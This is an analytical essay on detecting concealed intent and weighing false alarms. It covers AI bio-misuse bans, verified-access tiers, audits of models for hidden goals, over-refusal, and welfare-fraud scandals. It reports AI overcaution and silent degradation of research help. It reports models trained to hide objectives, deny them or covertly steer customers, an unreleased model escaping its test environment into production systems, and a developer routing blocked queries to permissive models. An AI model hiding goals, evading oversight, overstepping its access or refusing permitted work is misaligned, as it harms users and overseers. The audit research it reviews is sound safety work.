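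Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which the company had to make such decisions about particular scientists. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and this project could have made the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

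In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judges that these gave mostly clerical help. Blocking the work on the stronger models limited the effect without anyone having to decide what the researcher wanted.

The filters mostly allowed the other three projects. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Claude draft an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The application focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague, which could be concealment or ordinary confidentiality.

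Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It didn't have to settle their intent because they had got around its restrictions on where people can use Claude, which is the reason it gives for the bans in the venom and toxin cases. But location is a crude measure of danger. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

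Knowing a scientist's intent might not reveal whether their work is dangerous. Biopreparat, a Soviet programme discussed in the report's note on dual use, employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them.

The case for acting under such uncertainty is that a missed weapons programme could do far more harm than a wrongful ban. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that the company erred on the side of caution for this reason. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, went further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. But the published evidence shows only that scientists hid where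 they were while doing research that could be misused, some of it at institutions that worried Anthropic.

The bans also achieved less than the company wanted. The platform's operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through other companies. The developer had Claude write much of the code that sent blocked questions to more permissive models, by describing the code as a way to reduce over-refusal (the refusal of legitimate requests).

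Some scientists object to the whole approach. In June 2026 an anonymous biologist argued in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that all technology is dual use, so anyone who wants to restrict a tool should first show that it is unusually dangerous. The biologist added that biology advances more through slow laboratory work than through intelligence, and that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims about risk. The essay predates the September cases and concerns Fable 5's original filters.

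The point about laboratory work is a claim about how much an answer adds. In the virus example, if help raised the chance of success by only one in a million, answering would be worthwhile as long as fewer than one requester in 1,000 was malicious. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Much depends on this claim, so the complaint about secret tests is serious. The biologist also found apparent errors in a biology benchmark that Anthropic does share, including a question about a human organ whose data seemed to come from mice. These errors are a good reason to let independent experts examine the secret tests, though they don't show that those tests are flawed. The argument about the burden of proof is weaker, because the proof of danger might come from a pandemic.

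### Access for people who can prove who they are

AI companies can reduce the harm to innocent specialists by checking who they are and then relaxing the filters for them. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply for the less restricted version.

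Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main checks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business registration, description of the work | None by default |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Evidence of professional security work, staff background checks | 75 |
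| Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test them, review with the US government | 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, whose staff attack its systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Such permission is easier to check than intent, and it distinguishes a tester from an attacker who may take the same steps.

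OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in that scheme, describes Anthropic's security programme as similar.

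Verification can greatly lower the odds that an approved applicant is malicious. Suppose one person in 10,000 who wants help with the virus is malicious, and a check passes 90% of honest applicants but only 1% of malicious ones. About one in 900,000 of those who pass is then malicious, which almost meets the one-in-a-million limit in the earlier example. If malicious applicants obtain better credentials and 5% of them pass, the share rises to one in 180,000. Like any signal that takes effort to fake, the check also deters fewer impostors as access becomes more valuable.

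A stolen login gets around the identity check, because the company vetted only the login's owner. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The verification programme requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen one works. From 15 December 2026, the programme will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login methods even at the Defense level.

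Those rules don't stop a criminal with genuine credentials. Another attacker in the report broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Companies pay these bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense access and use a bounty profile to support their application. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, so it can look for misuse after approving them.

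Many honest people can't qualify. Independent researchers can't get Red Team access however skilled they are, and nobody can join on a free plan. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a new firm has to wait. The paperwork is also hardest for small users. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argues that Anthropic should have created a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. That would help many legitimate users, but a university post is weak evidence of harmless intent in biology, where several of the difficult cases involved working scientists at research institutions.

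Some researchers want similar tiers for biological data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, of the research organisation RAND, suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. According to the article, limiting public access could slow scientific progress.

A developer can also restrict what a tool returns, regardless of who uses it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes security tools that use Mythos to find a vulnerability or suggest a patch but reject requests to carry out an attack. As a result, fewer people need direct access to the model. But someone who ran such a tool on stolen code would still learn where the code was vulnerable.

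### Where intent still matters

A company can enforce a rule about effects without accusing anyone. When Fable 5 blocks a virologist's question, the same filter applies to everyone else, and the company doesn't have to judge the virologist's character. Such a rule is also harder to evade with a pretext or careful wording, because neither changes what the answer would enable.

Judging requests by their effect blocks innocent users along with malicious ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests, even a policy with exact information about what each request supplied couldn't stop the attacks without also blocking innocent users. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its biology cases, and now argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

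Even when two requests would have the same effect, a gatekeeper can often decide by checking a fact instead of a motive. The help desk can check whether the caller owns the account, and a security company can check whether the client owns the server. But a gatekeeper who checks only identity and permission will miss people who have both and hide what they want the work for, such as the engineer who plans to take a phone design to a competitor or a vetted biologist with a secret buyer.

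Intent also affects decisions that seem to be about effects. The chikungunya application alarmed Anthropic partly because of the planned experiments and partly because of what the military institute involved might want the virus for.

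## Can concealed intent be found in an AI agent?

An AI agent can also have a hidden purpose. Someone may have told it to advertise a product while posing as an ordinary participant in a discussion, or its training may have given it a goal that its developer doesn't know about. Intent here means a goal that the agent's behaviour serves across many situations, whether or not the agent has anything like a human mind.

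The kinds of evidence used to judge people's intent also apply to AI agents. An agent that coaxes others into revealing passwords seeks the same effect as a human thief. Its history can be far more complete than an employee's, because a developer can store everything it does. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. But the search looked for an effect, and it is harder to determine what the models were aiming at, because their instructions had told them they were in a simulation.

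Inconsistency is also evidence of concealed intent, though it is ambiguous. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 leading models on harmless questions, measuring whether their answers leaned toward a hidden objective and whether they contradicted what the model seemed to believe. For most models, both measures rose as the questions got harder. Models also make more honest mistakes on hard questions, so a contradiction alone is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

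Other methods can't be used on people. An auditor can question a model, then put a second round of questions to a fresh copy that has no memory of the first, whereas a human suspect would be on guard by the second round. An auditor with access to the model's internal computations can examine those too.

### Interrogating an agent

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, moderators can see what an agent posts but not the instructions its operator gave it. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a system that questions the agent. Its five categories of intent are genuine participation, covert promotion, pushing a political or ideological narrative, drawing information or actions out of others, and spam.

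A language model acting as moderator first reads the post and gives each intent a starting probability. It then asks up to three questions adapted from methods for interviewing people. The first is an unexpected question about the agent's process, such as how it chose where to post. The second is a request for details that someone could check, such as links the agent has shared. In the third, the moderator confidently asserts that the agent is serving some outside goal and invites it to correct the claim. Bot-Mod picks the wording of each question at random from several versions, so the agent can't prepare for an exact question.

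The moderator doesn't judge whether an answer sounds honest. For each intent, it calculates how probable that exact answer would be from an agent with that goal, and updates the probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(15.4 × fit)

The fit is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, minus the average for typical answers to the same question. The constant 15.4 comes from training examples, and the moderator rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose the moderator starts with a 60% probability that an agent is genuine and a 40% probability that it is promoting something. If the first answer's fit is 0.1 higher for a promoter than for a genuine participant, the probability of promotion rises to 76%.

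The moderator stops questioning the agent after the third answer, or earlier if it assigns a probability of at least 98% to the agent being malicious or to the agent being benign. Bot-Mod flags the agent if the combined probability of the four malicious intents is at least 50%.

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on posts and comments by three small language models instructed to pursue one of the five intents. In the communities used to set up the system, it caught 67% of malicious agents and flagged 9% of benign ones. In unfamiliar communities, it caught 58% and flagged 7%. Malicious agents were therefore seven or eight times as likely to be flagged as benign ones. On a network where one agent in ten is malicious, nearly half the flags would be correct, but if only one in 10,000 were malicious, about one flag in 1,350 would be correct.

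Based on the post alone, the F1 score for separating malicious from benign agents was 0.66 in both familiar and unfamiliar communities. Asking questions raised it to 0.75 in familiar communities and 0.70 in unfamiliar ones. The method of reading the answers also mattered. A language model that simply judged the same kind of interview caught more malicious agents in unfamiliar communities (70%), but it also flagged 15% of benign ones, giving a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

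Leaving out the request for checkable details made almost no difference, which is surprising because human liars are most often caught through facts from outside the conversation. But Bot-Mod scored only the wording of the answers and didn't look up the links, so this result is little evidence about the value of checking.

Three questions were often too few, and only about a fifth of cases reached 98% certainty. The verdicts in those cases were 93% accurate, compared with 73–77% for the rest. The list of intents is also fixed, so an agent whose purpose isn't on it gets the nearest listed label. The agents in the main test got their purpose from written instructions, and a goal that came from training might not affect the answers in the same way.

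### When nobody has said what to look for

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, examined detection without such a list. They first described ten categories of hidden intention in a model's answers: strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe code, covert advertising, political slant, telling users what they already believe, emotional manipulation, and disinformation. For each category they tested three publicly available models, and every model produced at least one example. This shows that the patterns exist, but not how common they are. "Intention" is also too strong a word for some of them, because training can make a model vague or overcautious without anyone wanting it to be.

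The researchers then had small models write answers to 4,000 prompts, with an obvious hidden intention in half of them. Other language models judged the answers, either knowing which category to look for or knowing only that they should look for manipulation. The last column shows what the precision of the uninformed judges would be if one answer in 100 were manipulative:

| Judge | Told the category: caught | Told: wrongly flagged | Not told: caught | Not told: wrongly flagged | Not told: precision at 1 in 100 |
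|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 10% | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 11% | 73% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 78% | 10% | 48% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 15% | 98% | 66% | 1% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged most of the innocent ones. o3 still missed a third when given all ten descriptions at once. But the rarity of manipulative answers is a bigger problem than the missing description. If one answer in 100 were manipulative, only 6–8% of the answers flagged by judges who knew the category would be manipulative.

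Some of the errors may not be real, since an answer could contain a second kind of manipulation that the researchers hadn't planted. But the planted examples were obvious and each fitted in a single answer, so subtler ones should be harder to catch. All four judges are well behind the best current models, though GPT-5.4 was no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

These low precision figures apply to single answers. An auditor looking for a hidden intention can ask a model thousands of questions and count how many answers the judge flags. Suppose a model covertly promotes a sponsor in half of its answers about shopping, and the judge performs like GPT-4.1 when told the category. The judge would flag about 490 of 1,000 shopping answers, compared with 100 from an honest model. If the model promoted the sponsor in only one answer in 1,000, the count would rise by less than one. Repeated questioning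 therefore makes up for a weak detector only if the auditor asks about a subject where the behaviour is common.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores its behaviour (reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective then searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). So auditors can find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but a test with four teams and one model can't show how often they would.

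Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the search many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, in each of 56 versions of a model, and trained each version not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

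The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary chat. The most useful added tool was a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58%. Another tool made the audited model write the user's next message. One audited model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, but when the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

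Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models, but less than the best questioning methods did. One tool altered that activity to make the model more honest, and the success rate fell to 22%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51% for the easiest type of model to 22% for the hardest, and nobody knows which type a naturally arising goal would resemble.

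Every model in the benchmark had something to find, and the investigator had ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to find. That matters because a real auditor has to be able to conclude that a model is hiding nothing.

### Reading a lie from internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of a hidden purpose. This written reasoning may become less informative as models get better at solving problems without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into methods that read a model's internal activity directly.

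One such method is the probe, which Anthropic's newer classifiers already use to screen for restricted content. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to recognise statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They avoided testing for intent to deceive, which is harder to define. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

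They then used eight versions of an open model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true ones, in which a model denied a goal it didn't have. The wording of the two can be identical, so the text alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and only 0.63 for the last. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on hidden goals.

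A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median area under the curve was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. It isn't clear that probing the models' internals revealed more than asking them directly, provided the auditor could see the answer probabilities.

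The probes can also fail to detect a goal. One version of the model steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with users on the free plan. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 47. When it denied the same goal to free users, the probe caught only 2% of the denials, a ratio of 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model in effect doesn't believe it has the goal, much like the Biopreparat scientists who thought their work was defensive.

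The probes also did well on falsehoods that nobody had planted for the experiment, though planted goals may be easier to read than natural ones. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with an area of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of six models. The test was easier because it left out answers that were only partly false.

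A detector with a high score of this kind can still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents under pressure, a probe for detecting falsification had an area under the curve of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. With a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 19%. These false alarm rates are per turn, so if errors were independent, a run of 30 neutral turns would have a 45% chance of at least one flag at the 2% threshold. The probe also read the activity of a different model that was replaying the agents' transcripts. Its success therefore shows that the transcripts contained signs of falsification, but not that the probe had read the agents' own internal states.

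### Models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that companies should plan as though they can't determine a model's aims, and treat advanced models like insiders with access to important systems. He assumes only that any capable actor with such access "can make mistakes or be compromised", not that models are malicious. Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code, as they could with older software. He therefore wants companies to decide for themselves what a model can access, and to keep records that don't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

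The comparison with insider threats is sound for access controls. Insider programmes already cover people who do harm unwittingly, and limits on access work without anyone inferring a motive. The comparison is less helpful for detection. Insider programmes look for debts, grievances and changes in behaviour, but a model that got a hidden goal from its training has it from the start of deployment. Like that of the North Korean IT workers, its behaviour would show no decline, and the model would already have had the goal when any baseline of its behaviour was recorded.

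Comparing a model with its peers could be misleading. Google's Facade system discards alerts that several similar employees trigger at about the same time. But copies of one model share whatever training put in them, so seeing a hundred copies do the same odd thing would not show that the behavior is harmless. Nadella partly addresses this by advising companies not to let any model verify its own work. A different model is a better check, though models trained on similar data may share some faults.

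The comparison with an employee also understates what a company can do, because a company can give the same task to fresh copies of a model and change only who the customer appears to be. An employer can't rerun an employee's day that way. This test would expose the Bird Labs model if someone thought to vary the customer's plan and ask about cloud computing.

How much an outsider can examine depends on the developer. A company that rents a model can question it but usually can't read its internal activity. Even specialist reviewers may see little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

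## What do false alarms cost, and who bears them?

Most false positives do little harm, perhaps leading to a call from the bank or a weaker answer from a chatbot. But a detector triggered by a subject, a neighbourhood or an irregular income keeps flagging the same people, so a few people can bear a heavy burden even when the average harm is low.

Even the average cost of a false alarm is hard to measure for card payments. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, cite estimates that only one in five payments that issuers treat as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Their improved model cut false positives by 54% on 1.85 million transactions from a multinational bank, a reduction they valued at €190,000.

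In 2015 the research firm Javelin estimated that American issuers wrongly declined about $118 billion of purchases a year, compared with about $9 billion of actual card fraud. The comparison is misleading because a customer whose card fails can often pay another way, while stolen money is usually gone. The fraud figure also excludes fraud that the checks stopped. About four in ten of the affected customers told Javelin they had stopped using the card, so issuers lose business too.

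### How often do AI systems block harmless requests?

Published figures for the same AI model can differ enormously, depending on what people ask it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but puts the share of sessions affected at under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports what happened when two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, ran their own questions:

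| What the count covers | How often the filters stepped in |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's general test tasks | about 8% |
| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | nearly 100% |

The first figure includes any real attempts at misuse. The other two come from testers who meant no harm, so every block was a false positive with respect to intent.

All three figures can be right at once. Suppose that 3% of a million sessions concern biology or security, and that the filters stop all of those and 1% of the rest. They would stop 39,700 sessions, or about 4%. The filters would rarely affect most users but would stop a biologist every day.

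Anthropic has since loosened the filters, including the biology filter in August. In September it reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) gives a cleaner measure of how much the filters reduce performance, because it compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity filters in a footnote, though according to paddo the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The blog also notes that in Anthropic's tests of the safeguards, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. This counts in the filters' favour, since nobody in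 those tests got the stronger model to do the harmful work.

The model itself seems to cause far fewer of the false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and political bias. Anthropic describes Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic was testing its own products, and the tests covered subjects where filters for weapons and hacking would seldom apply, so the results are consistent with Vals AI's.

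Catching more misuse often means refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A stricter cut-off on the same detector would be expected to have this effect. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, compared 32 language models and found a correlation of about 0.9 between how often a model rejected harmful prompts and how often it rejected harmless ones that sounded harmful. Those models are old now. Opus 5 suggests that a developer can catch more misuse while refusing fewer legitimate requests, though the filters around Fable show that the trade-off still exists.

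### When the person blocked is the defender

Security teams analyse malware and study working attacks to stop them, so their requests look a lot like an attacker's. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that filters built to protect the public hinder this work. When the model refuses an analyst's request, the analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps while an attack is under way.

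Bianco's main example is from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, running without its usual safeguards for a test, escaped from the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions, but the change delayed its response. Hugging Face works with such models routinely, and Bianco points out that most organisations would find it much harder to switch during an emergency.

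This is one incident, and the post gives no figures for how often security teams get refused or how much time they lose. Bianco advises organisations to measure their own refusal rates, which would help show how common these refusals are.

He is only partly right that attackers escape this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), measured a gap that gives attackers some reason to prefer the filtered models. The hackers in Anthropic's September report seem to have thought Claude worth the effort, since they went to considerable trouble to keep using it. But defenders who switch to an open-weight model lose the same amount of capability.

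In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes a smaller version of the problem. He asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he works on. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He could have applied to Anthropic's verification programme, but he objected to waiting several working days, handing over identity documents and giving up his exemption from data retention. Instead he used GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

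The post is angry and gives only one side. But if it is accurate, the filter stopped a repair that would have left attackers less to exploit. Anthropic would see only a blocked session and might count it as a success.

Similar complaints come from people whose work has nothing to do with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported that developers were having commissioned work blocked. One called it "a blanket category rule against 'games'". A studio is entitled to pay someone to rebuild its own old game, but the permission is in a contract that the model may never see. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes complaints about an earlier model and a surge in false positives from a new usage-policy filter. Such complaints show what kinds of mistake occur but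 not how often, because people who never encounter the filter don't post about it.

### Hidden limits

A user who gets an open refusal can rephrase the request, appeal or go elsewhere. At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards that didn't tell the user when they took effect. They applied to work on building frontier language models, such as the pipelines and computing systems for training them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's stated reason, concern about helping other developers build equally risky systems without matching protections.

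*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) gives Anthropic's original description of these limits. The safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, rather than pass the request to another model. AI researchers were furious. Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and changed the limits so that these requests went to an Opus model instead.

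Hidden limits, like the uninformative answers Wu and colleagues proposed, keep attackers from learning what to change, but they make a false positive much worse. An innocent researcher might spend days looking for a fault in their own work, and could never report the mistake so that Anthropic could correct the filter. Even people the limits never affected had reason to worry, because they couldn't know they were unaffected.

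That worry persisted in November. The developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, although it had limited some of Fable 5.2's skills during training. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had undermined a model for estimating IQ. Arbus said some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude follows too rigidly the rules it made for itself during a long task.

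Pearl distinguishes overcaution from sabotage by intent. Here the users were the ones trying to infer a hidden purpose, and they had little evidence except poor results, which ordinary mistakes also produce. But the June episode had given them reason to think a hidden purpose was more likely. Even if Arbus is right about every case, a tool that drops an instruction without reporting it has failed its user, and an observer can't tell from the result alone why the tool dropped it.

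### What the blocks buy

The argument for accepting false alarms is that filters affect a small share of sessions and can prevent very serious harm. Anthropic says that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's cybersecurity skills to do serious damage. In July it added a filter against the technique that had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. The filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's threat reports also show that people try to misuse Claude in seven areas, ranging from fraud to biology.

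None of this measures how much harm the filters prevented for each innocent person they blocked, which is the number that matters most. Suppose a wrongful block costs a user £20 in lost time and a successful attack costs its victims £10 million. The filters would then be worth having if they blocked up to 500,000 innocent requests for every attack they prevented. If nine out of ten blocked attackers succeeded with another model, the limit would fall to 50,000. A filter could pass this test and still treat some users badly, because the people it wrongly blocks aren't the people it saves from an attack.

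In November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay some releases. Its chief executive set out several steps to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One was to pause the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in CyberScoop: *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Amodei wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

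In June Anthropic released a model early, and innocent users had to put up with crude filters. This time it is delaying the release, so the company loses sales and every customer waits. That spreads the burden more evenly, but it also keeps the new model from defenders. Amodei's statement doesn't make clear whether the classifiers were missing too much misuse or blocking too many legitimate requests. The models already on sale keep their filters.

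### Does misuse training make a model suspicious?

Simeon Campos, who has worked on AI safety for years, thinks that safeguards may be damaging the models. He wrote *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) after an AI agent, by his account, in effect refused to obey his co-founder, known as Davidad. Campos argues that a model has to become extremely wary to withstand people who persistently seek forbidden help. He claims that this wariness then spreads to anything related to the forbidden subject and leaves the model "paranoid", to the point of acting against its own user.

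The mechanism is plausible, because developers do train models on attempts to trick them, and training can have effects beyond the cases it covers. But Campos infers the cause from a single incident, and the agent might have behaved the same way for other reasons. For example, it might have kept following rules it invented during a long task, which is how Anthropic explained the November complaints. That could lead an agent to defy its user without any training against misuse. However, Anthropic was explaining other incidents, and it has an interest in having its explanation accepted.

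Campos proposes a good test, in which researchers would write prompts ranging from nearly about hacking to plainly unrelated, and measure how often the model acts against the user's interests at each point. If he is right, this behaviour should rise steeply as the prompts approach hacking. Outside researchers could run this test. He also suggests comparing versions of a model with stricter and looser safeguards. That would be better evidence about the cause, because some subjects might lead a model to act this way even without safeguards.

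Campos also suggests that if commercial models are involved in more than half of critical cyber incidents, developers should remove the safeguards built into the models, since attackers get through anyway. This proposal is weaker, because the incidents include only the attackers who got through. These safeguards could have stopped nine out of ten attackers, and commercial models could still be involved in most of the remaining attacks. Campos would keep the separate filters for biological weapons, and he says the decision to remove the other safeguards should wait for experiments.

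### Benefits, debts and tax audits

If an AI model refuses someone's request, they can usually try another model, but people who depend on the state for income can't turn to another provider. Governments have made some of the most damaging false accusations on record.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having claimed childcare benefit fraudulently or without entitlement, mostly between 2005 and 2019. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

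The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help decide whose claims officials checked. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored each application from 0 to 1, using factors that included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

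The model was only part of the cause. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), a report by the National Ombudsman, examined a case in which officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of 232 families who used it before checking their claims. Officials treated the link to the agency as proof. All-or-nothing repayments then turned mistaken suspicions and trivial errors into financial disasters. A more accurate model would have led to fewer false accusations, but the penalty would have been just as extreme.

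Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government made a simple comparison between what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight and their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details, it assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. By this method, the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The method was bound to produce errors for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

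The government then left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

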